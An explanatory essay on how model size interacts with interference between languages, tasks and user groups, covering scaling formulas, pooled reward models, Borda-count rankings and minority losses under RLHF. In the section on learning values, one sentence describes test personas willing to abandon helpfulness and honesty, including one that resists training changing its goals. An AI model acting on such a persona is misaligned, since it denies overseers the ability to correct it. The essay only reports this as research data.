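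Interference still occurs in current systems. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examined models that rewrite informal text in standard spelling. The models performed best on most languages when the training data covered only one to four languages, and adding more data did not fix the problem. The study used a single model size, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would have avoided the interference.

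### Robot control and chemistry

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, giving it numerical rewards for its actions. Many agents contain a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring. Developers have often avoided training one agent on many tasks because the tasks interfered with one another.

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) trained joint agents with critics of up to one billion parameters on sets of simulated tasks, most of them robot control. Agents trained on a single task stopped improving with size at about 64 million parameters, while joint agents were still improving beyond 250 million. On a set of 20 humanoid tasks, the joint agent matched the final performance of the best single-task agents with one-fortieth as many updates. Conflicts between the tasks' gradients became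 rarer as the networks grew.

Size helped only after the researchers adopted a more stable design and a different loss function. When they enlarged an ordinary network, it got worse, whether it learned one task or several. They needed the changes because tasks with large rewards had dominated the shared updates, which a larger network would not have corrected.

The result also depended on how the agent received information about its task. When each task had its own output layer, joint training beat separate training only above a certain size. Nauman and colleagues also tested a version whose input included a task embedding, which is a list of numbers that the model learns for each task. With the embedding, joint training beat separate training at every size they tested on nine humanoid tasks. These scores are averages, so joint training could still have done worse on a few tasks. The joint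 agent also learned from experience on all nine tasks, while each separate agent learned only from its own.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether specialised designs for handling many tasks were better than a simple network of the same size. On sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, the simple network matched or beat them. Shrinking the critic reduced performance much more than shrinking the part of the agent that chooses actions, which makes sense because the critic has to predict rewards for every task.

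Performance kept improving as networks grew in these experiments, but by less each time. McLean and colleagues did not compare joint agents with separate ones, so their results show that size helps with many tasks but not how much interference remains. They also found a possible drawback to excess size. With 10 tasks, the largest networks had the most inactive neurons, a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. With 50 tasks, there were hardly any inactive neurons.

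A chemistry example comes closer to opposite answers for the same input. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The training data came from five large collections of physics calculations, which used different settings that can produce different energies for the same atoms. The models therefore also receive a code that identifies which collection's settings to imitate.

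Wood and colleagues increased the capacity of their small model by adding sets of parameters that it mixes according to the task and the types of atoms. A joint model with this extra capacity outperformed both the separate models and a joint model without it. The separate models also lacked the extra capacity, so comparing them with the larger joint model does not show how much of the gain came from joint training.

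### How the models know which task they face

All these models receive information about the task or can infer it from the input. In many of the experiments, the targets would contradict one another without that information.

| Experiments | What distinguishes the tasks | Would the same input often have different targets without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues, from English | A marker for the target language | Yes |
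| The same researchers, into English | The language of the sentence | No |
| Radford and colleagues | A marker for transcription or translation | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues and Foroutan and colleagues | The language of the text | No |
| Nauman and colleagues | A task embedding or separate output layers | Yes |
| McLean and colleagues | A task number | Yes |
| Wood and colleagues | A code for the calculation settings | Yes |

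Radford and colleagues explain that one recording can have several correct outputs, such as a transcript and an English translation, so the model needs to know which to produce. The developers had already removed this contradiction by conditioning the models on the task, so the larger models did not learn to reconcile contradictory targets. The remaining conflict was over model capacity.

The formula from Fernandes and colleagues supports this reading. They found no clear change in the loss floor for German when its share of the examples varied from 5% to 100%. Without the language marker, the floor would have changed. If 10% of the examples asked for German and the model could not tell which, even an ideal predictor would give German a probability of only 0.1 at the start of a translation. That would add 2.30 to the loss on the first German word at any model size. After that word, the language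 would be clear.

A model does not necessarily use the label it is given. Shaham and colleagues suggest that when one language supplies nearly all the examples, training puts little pressure on the model to use the marker for a rare one. The input may not identify the task either. A text that begins with "Die" could be English or German, so a language model may have to guess until it has seen more words.

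Whisper's data also contained differences in style that no marker identified. Some people write "you're" where others write "you are", and some write "$68 million" where others spell out the number. Radford and colleagues standardised such differences before counting errors, which cut the measured error rate by up to half on several test sets. Their comparison of joint and separate training therefore largely excludes disagreements about style.

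Speaker names caused a more visible problem. Many transcripts from the internet include the speaker's name, which a 30-second recording rarely reveals. Early Whisper models learned to add plausible names that were almost always wrong. The researchers corrected this by briefly training the models on transcripts without speaker names.

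## Does the capacity tradeoff end for good, or return as more groups are served?

In experiments by Shaham and colleagues, the translation models that stopped showing interference learned a fixed set of languages. Developers rarely keep the set fixed. They can add languages, tasks and text when a model has spare capacity, and a model large enough for the old set may be too small for the new one. Whether capacity conflict is temporary therefore depends on whether capacity grows faster than the demands on it.

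*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images instead of tokens. Adding languages, while keeping the data and compute for each language constant, made the models worse at the four original languages on all five benchmarks. A larger multilingual model then did better on all five than the smaller model had before the languages were added.

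### What each added language costs

The most detailed estimate of how demand for capacity grows comes from *ATLAS*, for which Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters in 774 runs. In 120 of these runs, they trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. They compared the loss on each language with that of a single-language model. The loss rose as the number of languages grew, but less in larger models.

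They fitted a formula that extends the one by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(K, N, D) = E + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^(−0.04) / D^b

K is the number of languages, and D is now the number of training tokens per language. The loss floor E is assumed not to depend on K, which is reasonable here because a text usually shows which language it is in.

Suppose a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model's size and the amount of text per language the same. The second term, the loss due to limited model size, rises by 16%. The third term, the loss due to limited training, falls by 5% because the model learns something about each language from the others. Interference therefore appears only in the second term, which extra parameters reduce. This helps explain why the researchers found that enlarging the model offset the penalty better than adding text did.

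*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* reports a similar result. It used one model size, and performance fell by about 40% by the time the training data covered 12 languages, even though each new language added data. When the total amount of data was capped, performance fell by about 52%. The study could not determine whether the cause was a shortage of parameters or something else, such as less training on each language.

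The formula also gives the most efficient way to add languages without raising the loss on any of them. The table shows how much everything else has to grow. The first row comes from a 2026 summary of *ATLAS* by two of its researchers, and the last row extends the same rule.

| Languages | Parameters | Total training text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 | × 1.96 |
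| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.68 | × 3.84 |
| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 5.3 | × 0.53 | × 9.3 |

Parameters grow roughly as the number of languages to the power 0.24, and compute as the number of languages to the power 0.97. Most of the extra compute goes to processing more text. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore takes about 3.84 times the compute, only about 4% less than training four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages.

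The larger model removes the interference, but it also costs more to run. The computing needed to run a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so after a fourfold expansion in the number of languages, every answer costs about 40% more, including answers in the languages the model already covered.

Some interference remained in the largest comparison of language pairs. The researchers trained models with two billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens needed to match a single-language model. A two-language model would need exactly twice as many tokens as the single-language model if the languages neither helped nor harmed each other. By the study's measure, it needed about 2.23 times as many on average when the languages shared a script and 2.39 times as many when they did not. They measured fewer than a hundred pairs directly and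 predicted the rest from other experiments. For pairs that interfered strongly in small models, such as English and Chinese, larger models came closer to needing only twice as many tokens.

### Who pays for the expansion

The remaining penalty is larger for English than for French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi or Swahili. The researchers compared the compute needed to reach a given loss with English-only training and with training on about 420 languages, and the multilingual model needed more. They suggest that other languages gain more from English than English gains from them. They give no single percentage for the extra compute, but describe it as slight in their summary.

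Part of the drop in performance comes from the multilingual vocabulary rather than from competition between languages during training. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, and a multilingual one has to cover many scripts. Using such a vocabulary worsened performance even when the researchers trained the model on only one language.

The most common language loses most, although the utility ranking of features predicts that small models neglect rare tasks. This difference comes from how the developers weighted the languages. The full collection had 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, but they gave English only 5% of the multilingual training mixture and no other language more than 1.42%. Had they kept the natural proportions, English would have dominated the updates and the rare languages would have been more at risk.

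A large group may also eventually do better with its own model than with a shared one. The researchers took multilingual models already trained on a trillion tokens and trained them further on a single language. At two billion parameters, these models at first beat new ones trained on that language from scratch, but the new models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Of the six languages whose text volumes the study lists, only English, Russian and French have that much text. Hindi has 7.9 billion tokens, so its speakers would probably do better with a model that starts from the multilingual one. Larger models reach the crossover later. By the fitted rule, a model ten times the size needs about 4.5 times as many tokens.

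### Adding values instead of languages

People's ideas of a good answer are harder to count than languages, but a chatbot has to learn them too. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines how the error of a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) grows with the number of values it has to learn. DPO trains a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model.

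An earlier version of the paper, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), gives this simplified upper limit on the error for new examples:

error ≤ 2 × K × Q² × e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

K is now the number of values. For each value, the training data contains Q statements that fit it and Q that do not. The error is the share of new statements for which training did not increase the model's preference for the right response.

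The limit rises in proportion to the number of values, K, but once the number of examples per value, Q, is large enough, the limit falls very fast as Q grows. Q therefore needs to grow only slowly as K increases. The limit drops below 1 at a Q of about 5.6 billion for one value and about 11 billion for 1,000 values. A thousandfold increase in values thus requires only about twice as many examples for each, although the total data grows about 2,000 times.

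Those quantities are far beyond any real collection of human judgments. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so at realistic values of Q the simplified limit gives no information about how well a model will do. It is more useful for showing how data requirements grow than for estimating how many comparisons a developer should buy.

The theorem also assumes that values are easy to separate. Each value has its own direction in the model's internal representation, at right angles to all the others, so the model needs at least as many dimensions as there are values. Statements that fit a value form a tight cluster on one side, and statements that do not fit it form another on the opposite side. All statements in a cluster have the same right answer, so no two people ever want opposite answers to the same statement. The theorem therefore covers capacity conflict but not contradictory targets.

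Im and Li checked the assumption about directions on statements written to express different personas, such as "risk-averse". In Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the personas' directions were nearly at right angles once they subtracted what all the statements had in common. The assumption is therefore plausible for this dataset, but the researchers chose clearly labelled traits, and real users' values may overlap much more.

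The researchers also trained two models to answer whether each statement was something the model would say. Each persona had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not, and they kept 10% of the statements for testing.

| Personas learned together | Test error, Mistral-7B | Test error, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

The error rose with the number of personas even though each one kept the same amount of data. But the researchers used different personas in each row, and the set of eight may have been harder. It included two similar personas that were willing to stop being helpful, honest and harmless, one to keep training from changing its goals and the other to behave better in the long run. Both models were about the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a larger one would have handled eight personas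 as easily as one. Their errors differed threefold, which suggests that something other than parameter count matters a good deal.

### Users of compressed models

Many people use a smaller model than a developer's best one because it is cheaper or runs on their own device. Developers make these smaller models in several ways. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Pruning deletes parameters from a trained model. Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one with fewer bits, which rounds its value.

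Distillation and pruning reduce the number of parameters, so they can bring back a capacity conflict that the large model no longer had. A distilled model has to fit what it learns into its own parameters, no matter how capable the model it imitates is. If the utility ranking applies to it, the skills it leaves out will mostly be those that rarely matter in its training examples.

The effect of quantization is less straightforward. Morris and colleagues found that models store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, while developers commonly use 16 bits to represent each one. Rounding to 8 bits can therefore leave plenty of room for everything the model has learned, but a model that had filled its capacity could not keep all of it at 3 bits per parameter. We can't tell from this what the model would lose first, because rounding happens after training and need not remove features in order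 of their ranking.

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested four multilingual models, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, in up to 23 languages. On automatic tests, quantization tended to reduce performance more in languages with less training data, and on average it reduced performance more in languages with non-Latin scripts. When people judged answers to realistic prompts, the damage was much greater than the automatic tests had indicated. Quantization occasionally improved results.

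The same study describes a "low-resource double bind": places where people speak poorly served languages often also have the least computing power. Compressed models may therefore work worst for the people who most need them.

Some quantization methods run sample text through the model to find which parameters matter most, then store those more precisely. Developers who use English samples could therefore cause some of this unevenness by harming performance in other languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested this on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found no disproportionate harm to other languages. Samples in other languages did not significantly improve results either, and may have made them slightly worse.

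This counterexample is narrow because it covers a single large model and relies on an automatic test, the kind of measurement that understated the damage in the earlier study. The researchers acknowledge that native speakers might have preferred the versions made with samples in their own language.

### Has capacity already outgrown demand?

The figures from *ATLAS* could support an optimistic answer. If parameters need to grow only as the number of languages to the power 0.24, doubling a model's size makes room for roughly 17 to 20 times as many languages. Extending the rule from 50 languages to all of the world's roughly 7,000 would require a little over three times as many parameters. A model with eight billion parameters would grow to about 26 billion, roughly a tenth of the size of Gopher, which dates from before 2022.

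There is also theoretical support. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) analyzes the space in which a model represents texts as lists of numbers. It proves that the capacity of this space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to keep the representations equally good, by the paper's definition. Guo and colleagues found similarly slow growth for features in general. Foroutan and colleagues saw no harm to English from 400 languages in their natural proportions. They attribute the problem mainly to limited capacity and the quality and distribution of the data, rather than to the number of languages.

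Small models are also improving, because developers have learned to train them on more and better text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a well-trained model can beat one four times its size. A small model today may give better answers in a rare language than the largest models did a few years ago. On this view, compression only delays the benefits of size for some users.

For languages, capacity will probably not be the main limit, because text is likely to run out first. The extrapolation to 7,000 languages requires about 36 times as much training text in total, divided equally among them, but most languages have far less text than Swahili. The fitted rule also does not account for repeated text, which brought diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili elsewhere in the study. Speakers of languages with little text could still get poor answers from a very large model, but the cause would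 be missing data rather than interference from other users.

The theoretical results show that enough room exists, but they do not guarantee that training will use it well. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* also measured a loss of quality in practice as languages were added, and the size of the loss depended on the data, the compute and the evaluation method.

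The argument from small models' progress is weaker. Better training uses a model's parameters more fully but doesn't add any. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model below the critical size recalled almost none of the rare biographies even after thousands of repetitions. A small model can therefore improve on average while its knowledge of rare subjects stays poor. Training text has also grown faster than parameter counts, as Morris and colleagues observed, so models have had to fit more text per parameter.

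Demand for capacity could grow much further if models had to learn individual tastes. Suppose each of a billion users had 1,000 bits of preferences that no one else shared. Storing them all at 3.6 bits per parameter would take about 280 billion parameters, before the model had learned anything else. The real figure could be far lower, because people's tastes overlap and a model can combine a modest number of shared features in many ways. A developer can also store each person's preferences outside the model and include them in the prompt. The model then only has to learn the general skill of following a description of what someone wants.

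## What remains when two users want opposite answers to the same prompt?

When users want opposite answers to the same prompt, a model trained on their pooled data keeps an error that does not depend on its number of parameters. For squared error and log loss, a short calculation gives the size of this error, both overall and for each group.

### The best compromise under squared error

Suppose that for some input, group g supplies a share w of the examples and wants the number t as output. A pooled model gives everyone the same output y, so its average squared error is

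sum over groups of w × (y − t)²

Let m be the weighted mean of the targets, the sum of w × t. Expanding the squares gives

(y − m)² + sum over groups of w × (t − m)²

The first part is zero when y equals m and positive otherwise, so the best output is the weighted mean. The other part does not contain y, so no output can reduce it, and it is therefore the minimum loss. With this output, each group's remaining error is the squared distance between its target and the mean.

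The simple model of Huang and colleagues shows how this differs from capacity conflict. Suppose that tasks A and B, with 95% and 5% of the examples, share one decoder instead of having one each. One feature of strength 1 determines the answer. A's users want the feature multiplied by +1, and B's users want it multiplied by −1. An encoder of width 1 captures the feature perfectly, but the decoder has to multiply it by the same number for everyone. The best number is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, which leaves these errors:

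- A: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01
- B: (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61

Making the model wider changes neither error. A model that always answered zero would have an error of only 1 for B's users, so the trained model is worse for them than one that has learned nothing. In the capacity example, the model never did worse on a neglected task than if it had learned nothing.

Giving both groups equal weight in training moves the best output to 0. B's error then falls from 3.61 to 1, and A's rises from 0.01 to 1. The average error over all users rises from 0.19 to 1 because most users belong to A.

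### The loss floor when people choose between responses

Reward models use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. Suppose that for one prompt and one pair of responses, group g picks response 1 with probability p. The loss floor follows in four steps:

1. A pooled model predicts the same probability q for everyone. Its average loss is −P ln q − (1 − P) ln(1 − q), where P is the overall share of choices that go to response 1. The groups affect this loss only through P.
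2. The loss is lowest when q equals P. Its value there is the entropy of P, H(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).
3. A model that knows the group can predict each group's own p. Its lowest average loss is the sum of w × H(p) over the groups.
4. The pooled model's excess loss is therefore at least H(P) minus that sum.

This difference is the **mutual information** between the choice and the group, given the input. It measures how much an ideal predictor's average loss falls when it is also given the person's group. It is zero only if all groups pick response 1 equally often. The measure is conditioned on the input because a message with cues about the group already supplies some of the information.

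Suppose 70% of users pick response 1 with probability 0.9, and the other 30% pick it with probability 0.2. The best pooled prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The losses in the table are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss, group known | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| Loss of the best pooled model | 0.451 | 1.011 | 0.619 |
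| Excess | 0.126 | 0.511 | 0.241 |
| Accuracy, group known | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the best pooled model | 90% | 20% | 69% |

The pooled model's loss cannot fall below 0.619. Of this, 0.378 comes from people in the same group choosing differently or one person choosing inconsistently, and 0.241 comes from not knowing which group the user belongs to. A small model would have additional loss, and only that additional loss shrinks as the model grows.

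Most of the harm falls on the minority. Its loss is 1.011, higher than the 0.693 it would have if the model gave each response a probability of one half. The majority's predictions become less confident but no less accurate. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.69 means that response 1 scores 0.80 higher than response 2. A chatbot trained to maximise this score learns to give everyone response 1, although the minority's own choices would put its score 1.39 below that of response 2.

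Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, split a reward model's loss in the same way, into the entropy of each group's choices and the distance between those choices and the model's prediction. They also find that the best pooled prediction is the weighted average of the groups' probabilities.

### Which response a pooled reward model ranks highest

With three or more responses, a reward model may not reach this loss floor, because it must derive every comparison from a single score per response. Suppose half of users prefer A to B by 2 points and are indifferent between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C by 2 points. Across all users, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Scores that fit these two rates predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*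 (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot always represent a mixture of several.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others, called the **Borda count** after a voting rule. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model with unlimited capacity, meaning that it can assign any score to any response.

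Ranking responses by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average utility. In one example, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 65% because 90% of people prefer it to C. The reward model, which ranks responses by Borda count, therefore puts B first.

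Disagreement does not always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible for small differences in taste, but it fails when a few people care much more than everyone else about one response, as with the Pell Grant.

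Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium compromise has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons and ranks first.

The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer included. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utility of each answer option to different political groups. They checked whether showing some options more often could change the Borda ranking. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and for 136 of these the top option changed. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

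Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers, to test the effect of pooling. For half of the comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, without marking which instruction the annotators had followed for each comparison. They then tested whether the models scored harmful answers above safe ones on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

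| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On each test, the pooled model did worse than the model trained for that test. The conflict was between instructions rather than people's tastes, but the pooled model lacked the same kind of information. The comparison did not vary model size, so capacity conflict may explain some of the difference.

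The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of the range reduced how often one of these models preferred the harmful answer on jailbreaks from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no change in its accuracy on helpfulness. A model can therefore learn that an answer is controversial without information about who objects to it. This is useful when developers can fall back on a cautious answer, but it does not help a chatbot decide whether to write two sentences or two pages.

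### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A developer who has to give everyone the same answer might choose the one with the highest average utility. A person's utility for a response is the score that explains that person's choices in the Bradley–Terry formula. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Two populations illustrate the problem:

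- In the uniform population, everybody has a utility difference of +0.41 in favour of response 1, so each person picks it about 60% of the time.
- In the split population, 65% of people have a difference of +2.44 and pick response 1 about 92% of the time. The other 35% have a difference of −5.29 and almost never pick it.

Response 1 wins about 60% of comparisons in both populations, and slightly more precise numbers would make the two rates equal. Response 1 is better on average in the uniform population, but response 2 is better in the split population, where the average difference is 0.65 × 2.44 − 0.35 × 5.29 = −0.27. With one comparison from each person, the data look the same for both populations however many people take part. Any method must therefore give both the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them.

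Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this for people who always pick the response they prefer. The proof by Shirali and colleagues covers any preference model in which the probability of a choice changes smoothly with utility. One form of the proof dilutes the population. If we multiply everyone's utilities by 1,000 in any population, then add indifferent people until the original group is one person in a thousand, the average utilities stay the same, but 99.9% of the comparisons become coin flips. Further dilution brings the data arbitrarily close to pure chance without changing the correct ranking.

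This result depends on a debatable way of measuring how much people care. In the split population, the minority outweighs the majority because its choices are more consistent, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as a stronger preference. But someone may pick British spelling every time without caring much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility is therefore a questionable target even when a developer can measure it.

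Asking each person twice distinguishes the two populations. If people answer independently each time, they repeat their first choice about 52% of the time in the uniform population and about 90% in the split one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same annotator to estimate how much utilities vary and then approximately correct DPO.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons per person and task a developer needs to rank chatbots by average utility. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. They prove that no method can do better. A simpler method, which estimates each person's utilities and averages them, can need a number that grows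 with 1/Δ² because its estimates are biased.

Few datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. The repeats would also have to concern the same task, and a person who remembers their first answer may give it again. Park, Liu and colleagues prove in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) that developers can learn the preferences of diverse users, but they too start from data that records which annotator made each comparison.

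The loss in average utility depends on the population. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse the worst case, with utilities between 0 and 1 and one comparison per user. Suppose users choose a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. Then for every training method, there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility. They assume the chatbot can give any mix of answers to any prompt, so a larger model would not escape this limit.

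Typical losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on comparisons from three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model trained on anonymous data agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for the one trained on labels on which all three types agreed.

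Knowing the average utility would not remove the loss floor. In the split population, response 2 has the highest average utility, but 65% of people reject it about nine times out of ten.

### A lower bound on what a minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues carry the argument from the reward model to the finished chatbot. They compare a chatbot trained on one pooled reward model with the best chatbot for a particular group, and score both by that group's own preferences. Their theorem states that the difference is at least

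c × ε × (1 − w)

where w is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are compared with those of the other groups. The constant c depends on how closely training keeps the chatbot to its starting point, and on the features that the reward model uses to score responses. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or more unusual.

The bound does not include the number of parameters, but this alone does not prove that size is irrelevant. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A larger model would have different features, so c could change with size. One factor in c measures how well the examples cover the features. It is zero whenever there are more features than examples, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The entropy calculation is stronger evidence that size is irrelevant because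 it allows any function of the input.

The last step of the published proof also appears to use a bound on the distance between two sets of parameters where it should use a bound on the squared distance. With the square restored, the bound is proportional to ε² × (1 − w)². This is weaker than the published bound, because both factors are less than one, but it is still positive whenever c and ε are. It also matches the squared-error calculation for two groups, where a group's leftover error is (1 − w)² times the squared distance between the two groups' targets.

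To test the effect of group size, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers an elementary school child could understand, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
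|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell below 50%, worse than a coin flip, as soon as the minority was outnumbered two to one. The two groups' preferences conflicted only partly, since the two accuracies in each row add up to between 114% and 137%. They would add up to 100% if both groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed.

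The paper's smaller experiment is weaker evidence about contradictory preferences. It used film reviews and GPT-2, an early language model. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. The chatbot trained on their pooled comparisons wrote positive text and ignored length. But a text can be both short and positive, so one answer could have satisfied everyone.

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and then train one chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the film-review experiment, this chatbot produced text that was both positive and short. In the experiment with simple and expert answers, GPT-4 judged on behalf of each group and preferred the new chatbot to the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. With pooled training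 at a ratio of 10 to 1, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. These rates come from only 50 prompts, so each has a margin of error of several percentage points. Both groups can gain because the original model's answers were not the best possible for either.

When the targets are exactly opposite, helping the worst-off group raises the average error. In the example with targets of +1 and −1, this rule would give an output of 0, as equal weighting did, and increase the average error from 0.19 to 1.

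Shirali and colleagues raise a different objection. Adding 10 points to all of one group's utilities can change which group appears worst off, even though it changes none of that group's predicted choices, which depend only on differences between utilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities gives a ranking that does not depend on these arbitrary added constants. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring each group's gain over a fixed baseline, but then has to justify the baseline.

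### Answering at random or giving both answers

When users want opposite answers to the same prompt, a chatbot can choose between the answers at random or put several into one response. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first aim distributional pluralism and the second Overton pluralism. It contrasts them with steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a particular perspective and therefore needs information about which one the user wants.

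Choosing at random does not lower the loss floor. Log loss already scores the probabilities a model gives to different answers, and 0.619 is the loss when those probabilities are the best possible. Random choice also does not satisfy more people on a single question. If 70% of those who ask about the Roman Republic want two sentences and 30% want two pages, always giving the short answer satisfies 70%, while giving each answer as often as people want it satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If the target is +1 for 95% of users and −1 for 5%, answering at random in those proportions gives an average squared error of 0.38, twice the error from always answering 0.9.

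It does, however, spread the disappointment more evenly. People who want the long answer now get it 30% of the time instead of never, and someone who asks three times has a 66% chance of seeing it. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of differently trained models preserves variety over repeated use, which especially helps in creative work. Someone who wants story ideas can easily discard the bad ones, but a person who asks once about a medical dose can't, and may not know that another answer was possible.

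Developers also have to know the right proportions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons alone do not reveal them. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie, and the favourites are A and C. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but the favourites are B and C. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a model trained on them should sometimes answer with A.

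Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a different random rule, needs only the comparisons. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, while ordinary training on a reward model can do far worse. But it gives minorities little protection. When one response beats every other by majority, the rule always chooses that response, so in the example where response 1 wins 69% of the time, the minority would never see response 2.

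Giving several answers at once works when people can easily ignore the ones they do not need. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends it for tools that advise voters, where a range of political views is more appropriate than a single one. It would also help in the Pell Grant example, because wealthier students can skip a short paragraph about the grant.

A response that contains both answers is a third option, and it removes the conflict only if each group likes it almost as much as its favourite. Someone who wants two sentences about Rome does not want them followed by two pages. Some people also object to seeing the other group's answer at all. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find deeply offensive, and showing both responses would still offend that 10%. When a chatbot has to act, for instance by booking one of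 two flights, it cannot do both, so it has to guess or ask the user.

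## What happens when models trained on human preferences get larger?

Larger reward models usually predict people's choices better on average, but the average can rise without predictions improving for every group of users. Three studies come closest to showing how model size affects users with conflicting preferences. Each trained reward models of several sizes on conflicting human judgments.

Capacity conflict and contradictory targets should have different effects as models grow. If groups compete only for capacity, a model trained on everyone's judgments should catch up with models trained separately for each group as it grows. If groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, part of the gap should remain at every size, because a larger model has the same loss floor. Researchers can observe this gap only if the training data include opposite labels for the same pair of responses and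 they score each group separately.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

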